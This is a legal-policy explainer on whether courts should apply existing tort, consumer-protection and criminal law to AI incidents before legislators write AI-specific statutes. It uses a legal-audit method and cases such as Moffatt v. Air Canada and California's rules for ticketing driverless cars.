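# Applying existing law to AI incidents before writing new AI rules

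## What does it mean to apply existing law first?

Under the existing-law-first approach, when artificial intelligence (AI) harms people, courts and regulators should apply the law they already have, and legislators should write new rules only for the harms that this law turns out to miss. The approach usually comes up after an AI incident, an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. The alternative is to start with an AI-specific statute, a law whose duties apply because a system is AI, whatever harm it does. The European Union has a broad one, the AI Act. The United States has no federal equivalent, but Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, nearly double the year before. Almost 150 of the 2025 bills became law.

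John Chisholm argues for holding back on new AI rules in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* (2026), an October article for the Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market institute. He says lawmakers who want a rule before anyone gets hurt should name the danger, show why current law doesn't adequately address it, and tailor the remedy to that gap. Otherwise, they should start with the laws that apply to everybody. If experience then reveals a harm those laws don't cover, Chisholm accepts that new legislation should address it.

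Chisholm's proposal rests mainly on the claim that AI is already regulated, though some of the reasons given concern panics and the incentives of regulators. Antitrust law forbids price-fixing by handshake or by algorithm, and fair-lending statutes cover a bank's software as well as its loan officers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada negligent over a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Lawyers call such laws technology-neutral because they define the conduct or the harm without naming the tool.

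### Three claims that sound alike

"Existing law first" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

- Order: find out what current law does about a harm, then decide whether to legislate. The check can come out either way.
- Presumption: AI-specific statutes need special justification, so the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes one.
- Abstention: legislators should pass no AI-specific statutes at all.

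It is easy to accept the claim about order and reject abstention. Suppose a legislator looks into fake nude images. She finds that her state's harassment law punishes the student who posts one of a classmate, but that nothing obliges the website to take it down, so she votes for a law that does. Congress has passed something on this pattern. The Take It Down Act, the main federal AI-specific law so far according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, AI-generated ones included, and gives the platforms it covers 48 hours to remove an image after a valid report. (It applies to real photographs too, so even this is only partly a law about AI.)

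Chisholm accepts the order and the presumption but not abstention. The G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) takes the same position with a softer presumption. It aims to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and to keep new regulation for novel matters that existing frameworks "cannot adequately address". Governments can agree to this wording while disagreeing about what counts as adequate. One may think a lawsuit three years after an injury is an adequate answer, and another may not. The law professor Gregory Dickinson favors a much stronger presumption in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), where he argues that legal change in response to new technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

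Outright abstention is harder to find. Elon Musk came near it at the G20 meeting that produced the Carolina Principles, where he said new things must be "default legal", as Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reported. But he was asking for an environment "relatively free of regulation", which leaves room for some regulation. The closest thing in legislation is a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Congress rejected it in 2025, and Senator Ted Cruz then brought it back as a separate bill. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the proposals would stop states from passing laws whose "primary purpose" is to regulate AI. States could still pass general laws on fraud, privacy or discrimination.

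Legislators can also take a middle course, which the slogan tends to obscure, and amend general law instead of writing an AI-specific statute. Cato wants any moratorium to make clear that states may update their general laws to cover violations committed with AI. CircleID's *Rethinking AI Regulation* proposes checking existing rules before passing any AI law, but it would also cut back Section 230, the US provision that shields online platforms from much liability for what users post. Cutting back Section 230 would be a large change in the law, though the text of the amendment need not mention AI.

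Checking existing law can also show that there is too much of it. Cato's example is transport, where the US Department of Transportation has considered changing its own general rules to make way for autonomous vehicles. Anyone who wants existing law applied first has to accept evidence of too much law as well as too little. But if people who presume that existing law should come first never accept any evidence of a gap, their presumption amounts to a refusal to write new rules.

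### The law that an AI case draws on

Whether current law covers a harm depends on what the law requires someone to prove. The concepts here are American, though most have close equivalents in other common-law countries.

Law comes from both legislatures and judges. Speed limits are set by statute, for example, while judges developed the rule that a shopkeeper must take reasonable care to clear up a spill before a customer slips on it, through one dispute after another. Tort law, the rules for compensating people for wrongful injuries, is largely judge-made and largely a matter for the states rather than Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). People who favor existing law talk so much about courts because a judge can extend an old rule to a chatbot without waiting for a legislature to pass a bill.

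Negligence is liability for harm that results from failing to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owed it. Take a driver who looks at a phone and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian has to prove four things:

- Duty: drivers owe reasonable care to people on and near the road.
- Breach: this driver was looking at a screen.
- Causation: the collision would not have happened otherwise, and it was the kind of result a driver could reasonably anticipate.
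- Damage: the pedestrian has a broken leg. Courts are less receptive when the only loss is money.

If the driver was delivering pizzas at the time, the pizza company may have to pay too, because employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work. No settled rule treats an AI agent as an employee for this purpose.

Breach is often hard to establish in AI cases because a court needs some idea of what a careful company would have done, and the norms for testing and monitoring AI systems are still forming. The opacity of these systems is also a problem, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone, without access to the underlying data.

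Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable no matter how careful it was. A demolition firm whose blast cracks a neighbor's wall pays for the wall even if it took proper care. The form that matters most for AI is product liability, which holds makers and sellers liable for harm from defective products. The injured person must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. One rationale is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than a customer can.

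A product can be defective in three ways. If the factory attached one kettle's handle badly and it comes off when the kettle is full of boiling water, that kettle has a manufacturing defect. If every kettle of that model vents steam onto the user's hand, the design is defective. If the outside gets hot enough to burn and nothing on the box mentions it, the warning is defective. Arguments about design and warnings tend to depend on whether the maker could reasonably have done better, so carelessness still matters in those cases.

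How much of this will apply to AI is unsettled. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder. In the EU, by contrast, a directive due to apply from December 2026 makes it easier to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

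Under consumer-protection law, a public agency can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A shop deceives its customers if it sells a "waterproof" watch that fails in the shower. A practice is unfair if it does substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. For example, a gym acts unfairly if it makes it practically impossible to cancel and then keeps charging people. *Application of Existing U.S. Laws to Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a survey by the trade group The App Association, notes that this law requires companies to be able to substantiate their claims about AI. The commission may also make a company delete a model that it trained on unlawfully obtained data. State versions of the law are often broader.

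Product-safety law sets public rules on what companies may sell or operate, which regulators enforce through standards, permits, reports and recalls. A company may not sell a cot with bars far enough apart to trap a baby's head, even if no baby has been hurt. These rules cover some AI products but not others. The Food and Drug Administration requires review of AI diagnostic tools before they go on sale, and carmakers remain responsible to the federal highway safety regulator for defects in automated driving systems.

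The Congressional Research Service's *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024) explains that criminal law generally requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella by mistake is not a thief, but probably would be if they knew whose it was and kept it. Recklessness falls between intention and mere carelessness. A driver who takes a mountain road knowing the brakes are failing does not mean to hit anyone, but consciously runs the risk. Federal law has no standard scale for states of mind, so the one prosecutors must prove varies by crime.

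Existing law applies straightforwardly to a person who uses AI to break into a computer. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, summarized in Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), tells the Attorney General to give priority to existing criminal statutes in such cases. Existing law is harder to apply when software does the forbidden thing and no human had the required state of mind. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* cites this problem as a reason to doubt that existing criminal law is adequate, but agrees that AI is not generally exempt from it.

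### Before the harm or after it

A driving test and a lawsuit over a crash both serve road safety, but the test comes before any harm and the lawsuit comes after it. Lawyers call the first kind of measure *ex ante* and the second *ex post*. *Ex ante* measures include licences, mandatory testing and limits on what a system may do, while *ex post* measures include damages and most punishment. The law professor Catherine Sharkey writes in Lawfare that a central public authority sets safety standards in advance, whereas product liability relies on injured people to bring their own suits.

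The line between ex ante and ex post law is blurry. Tort liability also prevents harm, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. How well this works depends on whether the company believes that someone will detect the harm, trace it back to the company and win in court.

Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that acting beforehand is worth more when a harm is hard to reverse or arrives too fast for any response, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or a fake video in the last days of an election. But legislators must then predict the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses, and a wrong guess can block useful things. Acting afterwards lets courts learn from what happened, but by then people have already been harmed.

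Regulation and liability also place costs on different people. Developers pay for regulatory compliance first and usually pass the cost on to customers. With liability, the victim bears the loss until a court shifts it. Some victims cannot afford a lawyer, and others each lose too little to make a suit worthwhile, even when the total loss is large. Curl and Rozenshtein think a system that relies heavily on liability may systematically undercompensate both groups.

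Existing law can act before harm occurs, as the old rule about cot bars does, and a new AI statute might only let people sue afterwards. The complaint that existing law comes too late is therefore strongest where liability is the only existing law that applies. A regulator can keep a medical device off the market, but no regulator in the United States has that power over the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Federal review of some models before release was still voluntary in September 2026, according to Axios.

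### Who holds the view, and who doubts it

Free-market institutes are the approach's most natural supporters. Chisholm's publisher and Cato both support it, and *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, also argues for relying on existing laws and institutions. Some legal scholars, including Dickinson, agree. Australia's Productivity Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, has taken a similar position, as have senior US officials such as the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios.

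The call to enforce existing law against AI has much wider support than the rest of the case. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books", as quoted by Mondaq. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what is needed while legislators argue. Neither statement implies a presumption against new statutes, since a person can want existing laws enforced hard and also want new ones.

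Those who doubt this approach have different objections. An essay in Harvard's JOLT Digest argues that lawmakers should adopt adaptable AI laws now, before the problems grow. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, urged the G20 governments to set up safety testing for AI systems, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. A liability suit is a poor substitute for such testing. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, defends having rules but thinks people exaggerate the contrast with America. She told Axios that the two sides often address very similar concerns, with the American safeguards "often" coming through court cases.

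## How is an incident tested against existing law, and what counts as a gap?

A legal audit tests whether current law deals with an AI incident by comparing the facts with each requirement of each law that might apply, to see who would be liable and for what. Lawyers do most of this for any client with a complaint. The less familiar part comes at the end, when the auditor has to say what kind of failure, if any, they found.

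### The steps of an audit

Suppose a garden shop's chatbot tells a customer that a weedkiller is safe around dogs. She sprays her lawn and her dog dies. A legal audit has no official form, but one for this incident would go roughly as follows.

1. Establish the facts. What did she ask, what exactly did the chatbot answer, and does anyone have the log? Did the bottle carry a warning? Did the weedkiller actually kill the dog?
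2. List everyone who could be responsible. Curl and Rozenshtein offer a useful checklist that runs from chip makers, cloud providers and data suppliers through model developers to the companies that deploy applications, the platforms that support them and the end users. The serious candidates here are the shop (the deployer), the developer of the underlying model, and any firm in between that turned the model into a shop assistant. The weedkiller's maker belongs on the list too.
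3. List the laws that might apply: negligence, product liability, consumer protection, the contract of sale. Most of them are technology-neutral, so a search of the statute book for "AI" would miss them. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, recalls a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.
4. Check each law one element at a time. A single missing element sinks a claim. If the dog had also eaten rat poison, the negligence claim might fail on causation however bad the chatbot's advice was.
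5. Ask who could enforce the law and what the victim would receive. The customer could go to a small-claims court, but American courts generally treat a pet as property, so she might get little more than the dog's market value.
6. Classify the result.

Generative AI makes it harder to list the responsible parties. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas, Selbst and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) points out that a base model's developers may not know how others will later adapt it, or for what purpose. The shop using the model may know little about how it works. Each can plausibly say that the other was better placed to prevent the accident.

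### The five results

The garden-shop case can come out in several ways, depending on details that have little to do with AI.

| Result | In the garden-shop case | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | The shop carelessly gave bad advice, and a court makes it pay | Apply the law |
| Legal uncertainty | Lawyers disagree about whether the model's developer also owed the customer care | Official guidance or a test case |
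| Enforcement gap | The shop is liable, but nobody kept the log and the regulator has no staff for garden chatbots | Money and staff, perhaps a duty to keep records |
| Remedy gap | The customer wins and receives the market value of an elderly mongrel | A changed remedy |
| Coverage gap | None, because negligence law can reach careless advice | A new rule |

One incident can produce more than one of these results, because each law has to be applied to each defendant separately. The shop's liability may be clear while the developer's is uncertain.

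Only a coverage gap means that no existing law covers the conduct, but the other problems may also need legislation. Courts can sometimes adjust a remedy, but a large change usually takes a statute, as does funding for inspectors. Legal uncertainty can be much easier to fix. The American court rules on exchanging evidence once listed documents, papers, books, photographs and the like, and by 1970 lawyers needed to know whether computer data counted. As Bennett Moses recounts, the rule-makers added it to the list.

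A harm can also move from one category to another. The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from discriminating against disabled workers, but it was unclear whether it protected a healthy worker whose genetic test showed a risk of future disease. The federal employment commission said in its 1995 manual that it did, and such guidance can settle an uncertainty. But the Supreme Court later read the act as protecting people with present limitations rather than potential ones, which Bennett Moses took as an implicit rejection of the commission's view. After that, the case for a coverage gap was strong. Congress passed a separate law against genetic discrimination in 2008.

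### Where the categories come from

Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, finds that new technology causes four recurring problems. It may need special laws, it may leave people unsure how old rules apply, old rules may cover too much or too little, and some rules may no longer serve a purpose. She was writing about railways, in vitro fertilization and computers rather than AI.

Her account of legal uncertainty, which she separates from doubts about the facts, is the most useful part for an audit. The law is uncertain, to a greater or lesser degree, when everyone knows what somebody did but lawyers are not close to agreeing on the consequences, or have powerful arguments for more than one answer. For instance, in vitro fertilization made it possible for one woman to supply the egg and another to bear the child, so a rule giving custody to "the mother" no longer made it obvious which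 woman should have custody.

Careful drafting cannot remove every doubt about what a law covers. A legislator who bans vehicles from a park can specify in advance whether bicycles count, but cannot do the same for an invention that nobody foresaw. Old laws have this problem, and an AI statute will have it just as much once the technology changes.

*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) sorts the difficulties by the kind of question they raise. For a driverless car on a highway, the first question is whether a speed limit written for human drivers applies. If it does, the second is whether applying it still serves the rule's purpose. The third is whether the decision should go to a court that can stretch the old rule, a legislature with wider powers, or an agency with more expertise. Depending on the answers, officials can extend existing law, write new law or rethink the whole regulatory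 arrangement. An open casebook, *Technology Law* (2025), teaches a version of this method.

Crootof and Ard think that "most existing law can be applied to most new technologies most of the time". They are also wary of the word "gap". In one example, which they borrow from a colleague's class, a world has one set of laws for houses and another for boats until someone invents the houseboat. One can call this an overlap, since both sets of laws might apply, or a gap, since neither was made for floating homes. Though the facts are the same, people who call it an overlap will tend to ask for the old law to be clarified, while calling it a gap helps the case for a new one.

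This matters for reading the best-known count of AI gaps. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, a fellow in AI governance at Arizona State University's law school, searched four databases of academic literature in the hard and social sciences. His search brought up 5,240 candidate articles, which he screened down to 241, published between 1976 and February 2018. From these he extracted fifty existing or expected "regulatory gaps" that AI causes in the United States, and sorted them using an adapted version of Bennett Moses's categories. His own summary, Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, gives the distribution:

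- Uncertainty: 42 percent, or 21 of the fifty. One case is whether certain American weapons already count as "autonomous" under the Pentagon's own definition.
- Targeting: 26 percent, or 13. Here the law covers AI when it shouldn't, or fails to cover it when it should. Gutierrez thinks Colorado's drunk-driving law covers too much, because it may blame an intoxicated owner for a crash that a fully autonomous car caused on the way home.
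- Obsolescence: 20 percent, or 10. California requires an insurance discount for safe drivers, which makes little sense for people whose cars do the driving.
- Novelty: 12 percent, or 6. The Food and Drug Administration validates medical devices with controlled trials, but a diagnostic algorithm that keeps learning may be a different device by the time the trial ends.

Gutierrez concludes that few if any of the fifty require an overhaul of government and that adapting existing policies would deal with most of them. This is decent evidence for checking existing law first, but weaker evidence that existing law is nearly enough.

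His "regulatory gap" is much broader than a coverage gap because it includes unsettled law and even excessive law, so the study doesn't show that there are fifty harms the law can't reach. The 12 percent for novelty isn't the share of coverage gaps either. Some of the targeting cases presumably involve harms that the law misses, which would raise the share. But the medical example isn't a coverage gap, since an agency already has authority over the device and lacks a good way to test it.

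The count also gives every gap the same weight, so a pointless insurance discount counts as much as an autonomous weapon. The literature it covers ends in early 2018, before modern chatbots and AI agents. Wang and Barocas argue that the regulatory tools of that period suited predictive systems, which do one defined task that an evaluator can check against known answers. A general-purpose model has no single task that can be checked this way. A new search would certainly produce different examples and might well produce a different distribution.

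### The airline refund: covered

The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the same website. Under the policy on that page, passengers could not claim the rate after travelling.

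Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, applied for the reduced fare within a week, and exchanged emails with the airline for months. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". Air Canada says it offered a $200 coupon.

The tribunal, an online body in British Columbia that hears small claims, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. That is an ordinary tort with five elements, and the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, went through them in turn:

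- Duty: the airline was selling a service to a consumer, so it owed Moffatt reasonable care.
- An untrue or misleading statement: the chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy.
- Carelessness: Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It argued that the right answer was elsewhere on its site, but could not explain why customers should check one part of a website against another.
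- Reasonable reliance: Moffatt believed the chatbot, and had no reason to think the other page more trustworthy.
- Damage: Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Rivers called the airline's attempt to blame the chatbot "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The damages look C$20 too low. The two fares in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the price of the outbound bereavement ticket is also off by ten dollars.) Moffatt had no lawyer and hadn't named the tort. The process took fifteen months from the first refund request, which is slow for a dispute over a plane ticket, but the remedy roughly matched the loss, so the result is "covered".

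Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, describes the decision as an incremental development of older law about pre-programmed automated tools. The law academic Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to an academic mailing list, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases to follow.

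Air Canada also defended itself badly. It said its contract terms protected it but never filed the relevant terms, so the tribunal could not interpret them. A company with a clear disclaimer and a competent defense might do better.

It isn't certain that this was an AI incident. Air Canada never explained what sort of chatbot it was using, and *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the law firm McMillan, observes that the decision leaves open whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This uncertainty does little to weaken the audit, because none of the five elements depends on the technology. But people who cite the case as proof that courts can handle generative AI are overstating what it shows.

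### The driverless U-turn: an enforcement gap

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo robotaxi for an illegal U-turn and found nobody at the wheel. The department wrote online that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", and the officers told Waymo about the "glitch" instead of issuing a ticket (Newsday, 2025). A sergeant explained that officers could leave a parking ticket with a vehicle, but could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation.

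This looks like a clear coverage gap, though an audit gives a slightly different answer. A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the state's new rules address "the gap in how moving violations are handled" for autonomous vehicles, according to *Waymos, robotaxis can now be ticketed by California police. But how?* (2026).

Waymo is the obvious party to hold responsible. A negligence claim against it fails at once, because the car hit nobody and there is no damage to compensate. Traffic law prohibited the turn, but the police believed they had nobody to cite. (They may have been wrong. A court might have read "driver" or "operator" generously enough to include the company, but without a ticket no court had occasion to decide.)

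The remaining option is to enforce the company's permit. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *AB 1777* (2024), a staff analysis of an early version of the bill, notes that companies had to certify that their cars could obey the rules of the road. A traffic offence would therefore, in theory, prove a breach of the permit. But the DMV's only formal sanction was to take the permit away, and shutting down a robotaxi service would be an unreasonable response to one U-turn.

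Existing law covered the conduct, at least on paper, but nobody had a workable way to enforce it. This is an enforcement gap, with some legal uncertainty about the ticket itself. According to the same analysis, San Francisco's police had already been unsure whether they could cite a driverless car and whom to name in the citation.

Legislators had dealt with the problem before the San Bruno stop by passing Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, but its main provisions took effect only on July 1, 2026. An early draft of the bill would have sent ordinary citations to the manufacturer and required it to fix any technical fault within 60 days of a conviction. According to Plural Policy's summary, the later text instead lets an officer who sees a violation issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" stating the alleged offence, date and time. The company must report the notice to the DMV within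 72 hours, according to Police Magazine's *New California Law Allows Officers to Ticket Driverless Vehicles* (2024).

The DMV then investigates and decides what repair, if any, is necessary. If the company can't fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, as The Washington Times (2026) reported.

Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* is right that the law closes the loophole, if the loophole was that officers had no form to fill in and nobody to send it to. But it is wrong that the law mirrors the consequences human drivers face. A human driver who makes an illegal turn can expect a fine and points, which raise insurance costs and may eventually lead to the loss of a licence. A notice starts an investigation, and the DMV decides what happens next.

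That may be a better response to bad driving by software, since one repair can correct every car in the fleet. It also means that the enforcement gap has closed only if the DMV acts on the notices. Otherwise, San Bruno's officers can write up a driverless car but do little else.

California's experience fits the existing-law-first approach quite well, because a specific failure led to a specific rule. It also shows that this process can take years. The state finalized its regulations for driverless cars in April 2018, but its police did not get a form they needed until more than eight years later.

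### Where the method is weak

People who agree on the facts and the statute can still disagree about whether AB 1777 left a gap, depending on what they think traffic tickets are for. If tickets exist to make roads safer, a notice and a software repair may be enough. Someone who thinks they exist to punish lawbreakers, whether people or companies, will still see a gap, because companies face lighter consequences than drivers.

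Bennett Moses says that a rule covers too little only in relation to some goal, and most rules have several. Crootof and Ard make the same point with speed limits. If the limit exists because humans react slowly, a car with much faster reactions might not need it, but if it exists to save fuel, it should still apply to that car. They also warn that people have reasons to describe a technology as outside the law. For example, a company may hope to escape a rule, or a campaigner may want a new one.

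An auditor can't remove this problem but can make it visible by writing down what the law should achieve before checking whether it does. Without a stated goal, a finding that "there is a gap" isn't much use to readers who might have a different goal in mind.

Two competent auditors can classify the same incident differently, one calling the law unsettled and the other calling it settled but inadequate, which is a coverage gap. The response to unsettled law is to bring a test case and wait for the ruling, while the response to a coverage gap is to write a bill. No coverage gap can ever be proved if auditors can always answer that a court might still read the law generously. It helps to specify which court would have to accept which argument, and how long people should wait for it to do so. Even a win may settle less than it seems to, because a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British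 Columbia does not bind higher courts there, let alone courts in California.

These incidents are a poor sample of AI harms. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and the Waymo made its turn in front of a group of police officers. Harms that leave no record, or that victims never connect with an AI system, don't get an audit. According to the California committee's analysis, San Francisco learned of many stalled driverless cars only because people called 911. City officials thought the calls represented a fraction of the total, since most came late at night, when few people were around to notice. The DMV did not hear about these cases because its reporting rules did not cover them.

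Counting incidents can also make existing law look less effective than it is. When a company fixes a chatbot before it misleads anyone because it fears liability, there is no incident to count. Crootof and Ard note that people easily overlook this influence and concentrate on the prominent cases where the law seems to fail. So although one careful audit can establish that a gap exists, a tally of audits can't show what share of AI harms the law handles well.

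## Why not write new AI statutes straight away?

Dickinson argues that statutes written for a new technology usually do damage of their own, and that judges applying old, general rules will usually do better. On his view, even a law that seems merely redundant, such as a ban on AI fraud in a state that already bans fraud, can do harm.

His case has five premises:

- Legislators cannot foresee how a technology will develop.
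- General law already reaches most of the harm it does.
- Special statutes favor large incumbents.
- Those statutes age badly and are hard to amend.
- Courts learn from real disputes.

He accepts that new technology often calls for some legal change, though he thinks this mostly means working out how the new thing fits the old rules. Someone might also accept only some of the premises, for example by agreeing that Congress is hopeless at predicting AI but doubting that courts are any better at handling it.

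### Presses, comics and elevators

In Dickinson's view, people have repeatedly marveled at an invention, then feared it, then legislated. The Catholic Church first hailed the printing press as a "divine art", but as the Reformation spread, the Church began to require papal permission for new books and drew up an index of forbidden ones. The English Crown licensed printers and had censors read their work before publication. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, the US Senate held hearings, and publishers adopted a strict code to keep the government from writing one.

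Elevators are the best of his examples because the early ones were dangerous. In 1854 Elisha Otis demonstrated a safety brake by standing on a platform while an assistant cut its rope. Three years later the Haughwout store in New York installed a passenger elevator, then took it out because customers wouldn't use it. When accidents reached court, judges applied ordinary negligence law and asked whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures then added specific rules. Many states banned anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that went faster than 200 feet per minute. New York banned women from operating one before seven in the morning, and Minnesota required licensed operators in cities of more than 50,000 people.

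Some of these rules look silly now, but others from the same period required safety clutches and automatic doors, according to a footnote in Dickinson's article. Elevators became safe under both negligence law and detailed statutes, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The printing press is a worse example for his argument. By his own account, the Crown turned to licensing because punishing printers came too late, when copies of a pamphlet were already everywhere. The Crown had no business suppressing the pamphlets, but its reasoning about timing was sound, and people who want AI safety rules reason the same way about harms that spread fast.

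The examples are also all panics that look foolish in hindsight. A list of early rules that saved lives would support the opposite conclusion. These cases show that legislators sometimes panic, but we can't use them to estimate how often early legislation is a mistake.

### Nobody knows enough, including judges

Dickinson takes his argument about foresight from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that the knowledge a planner needs exists only in pieces, scattered among the people concerned. To write ideal rules for self-driving cars, legislators would have to understand sensors and machine learning. They would also have to know how people in each town drive, how much risk those people accept, and what they would give up for convenience. Legislators could in principle learn the engineering, but Dickinson argues that nobody can collect the rest, because people often don't know their own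 preferences until they have to choose.

He compares AI with alcohol, which researchers have studied for at least a century while still disagreeing about whether moderate drinking is good or bad for us. Yet states now ban certain deepfakes without knowing how much worthwhile political parody they are discouraging.

The comparison doesn't fully support Dickinson's argument. Governments ban drunk driving without knowing the ideal amount to drink, and hardly anyone thinks they should have waited to find out. A statute doesn't have to be ideal to be better than nothing. Dickinson warns against the "Nirvana Fallacy", the mistake of comparing a real institution with a perfect one, but he comes close to making it when he objects that legislators lack the information for welfare-maximizing rules.

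Courts have a knowledge problem too. A judge or jury in a design-defect case may have to decide whether a safer design was feasible, after hearing from experts whom the two sides are paying. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, is pessimistic about both institutions. She thinks the government lacks the agility and expertise to solve the problem alone, and that plaintiffs have had little success against technology companies. (Her own proposal is to make AI engineers obtain licences.)

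Dickinson would answer that courts decide one dispute at a time, with known facts and two sides that each want to win. This is an advantage because a court that misjudges one chatbot makes a smaller mistake than a legislature that misjudges all of them, although the difference shrinks once other courts follow the decision.

People who favor restraint disagree about whether to rely on judges. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that early regulation cuts short the period in which people learn from experience. But according to the Institute for Law & AI, Kevin Frazier has argued elsewhere that relying on existing tort law would also be premature, because the norms around AI are still new and judges lack the technical expertise. He wants a federal moratorium to stop the states from developing a patchwork of liability rules. The institute disagrees with him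 and considers liability the most suitable tool for many of the problems. If Frazier is right about judges, relying on existing law would leave AI incidents to courts that aren't ready for them either.

### How far general law reaches

Dickinson is more convincing on defamation. ChatGPT produced a false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Existing defamation law can apply to machine-written statements because it has never required the defendant to write the words personally. The defendant must have published a false and damaging statement and been at fault in doing so, usually by being at least careless. In 1983 a Georgia court applied this test to a telephone directory that had printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On the same principle, a company may be liable if it learns that its chatbot keeps repeating a falsehood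 and does nothing.

Some courts have reached similar results with newer products. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June 2026 that held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves.

Self-driving cars are harder. Suppose a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, hits someone, and nobody can trace the error to any particular programming decision. Dickinson lists several things a court could do:

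- Leave the loss where it falls, so that the victim has to rely on insurance.
- Hold the maker strictly liable.
- Presume carelessness and make the maker disprove it, as courts have long done for accidents that rarely happen without someone's negligence. In the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyotas, a federal court let claims proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert couldn't identify a specific software bug.
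- Compare the system with everyone else who does the task. Under a test that the law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes, an AI is reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the humans and AI systems doing the same thing.

He declines to choose between them and says several could work, which shows that courts have options. But the same victim gets nothing if the court leaves the loss where it falls, and full damages if it holds the maker strictly liable. A legal audit would class this as serious legal uncertainty, because neither carmakers nor pedestrians can plan without knowing which rule a court will apply.

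General law can also give answers that are each sensible but odd in combination. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman's argument that AI "breaks" the law in this way. A leading AI company can answer privacy and copyright complaints by contending that data is public enough to scrape, then contend that the same data is private enough to keep secret when someone wants to inspect what it trained on. Each argument may be reasonable in its own branch of law. A legislature can consider both arguments together, but a court hearing only one of the disputes usually can't.

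### Incumbents can shape statutes and precedents

Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to end up writing the rules that are supposed to restrain them, because they care far more about the details than any voter does and regulators depend on them for technical knowledge. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A real-estate developer, Alastair Mactaggart, was backing a ballot initiative for strong privacy rights, and legislators quickly passed a statute to head it off, relying in part on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. The state's own impact assessment expected large companies to absorb the law's costs more easily than small ones. More recently, Bluesky, a small competitor to the big platforms, stopped operating in Mississippi in response to the state's law on checking the ages of social media users.

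Dickinson concludes that the real choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". But he also concedes that California's law meaningfully expanded users' rights and prompted other places to consider something similar. Industry capture makes statutes worse, sometimes much worse, but on his account users were still better off with a law that industry had helped write than they would have been with no law.

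He also distrusts the officials who enforce such laws. The Food and Drug Administration is blamed if it approves a drug that hurts people, but hardly anyone notices if it delays a drug that would have saved them, so it has a reason to be too cautious. This is a good argument against giving officials wide discretion, but it supports relying on general law less well, because general law often gives them more. For example, the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair" practices is far vaguer than a rule that deepfakes must carry a label.

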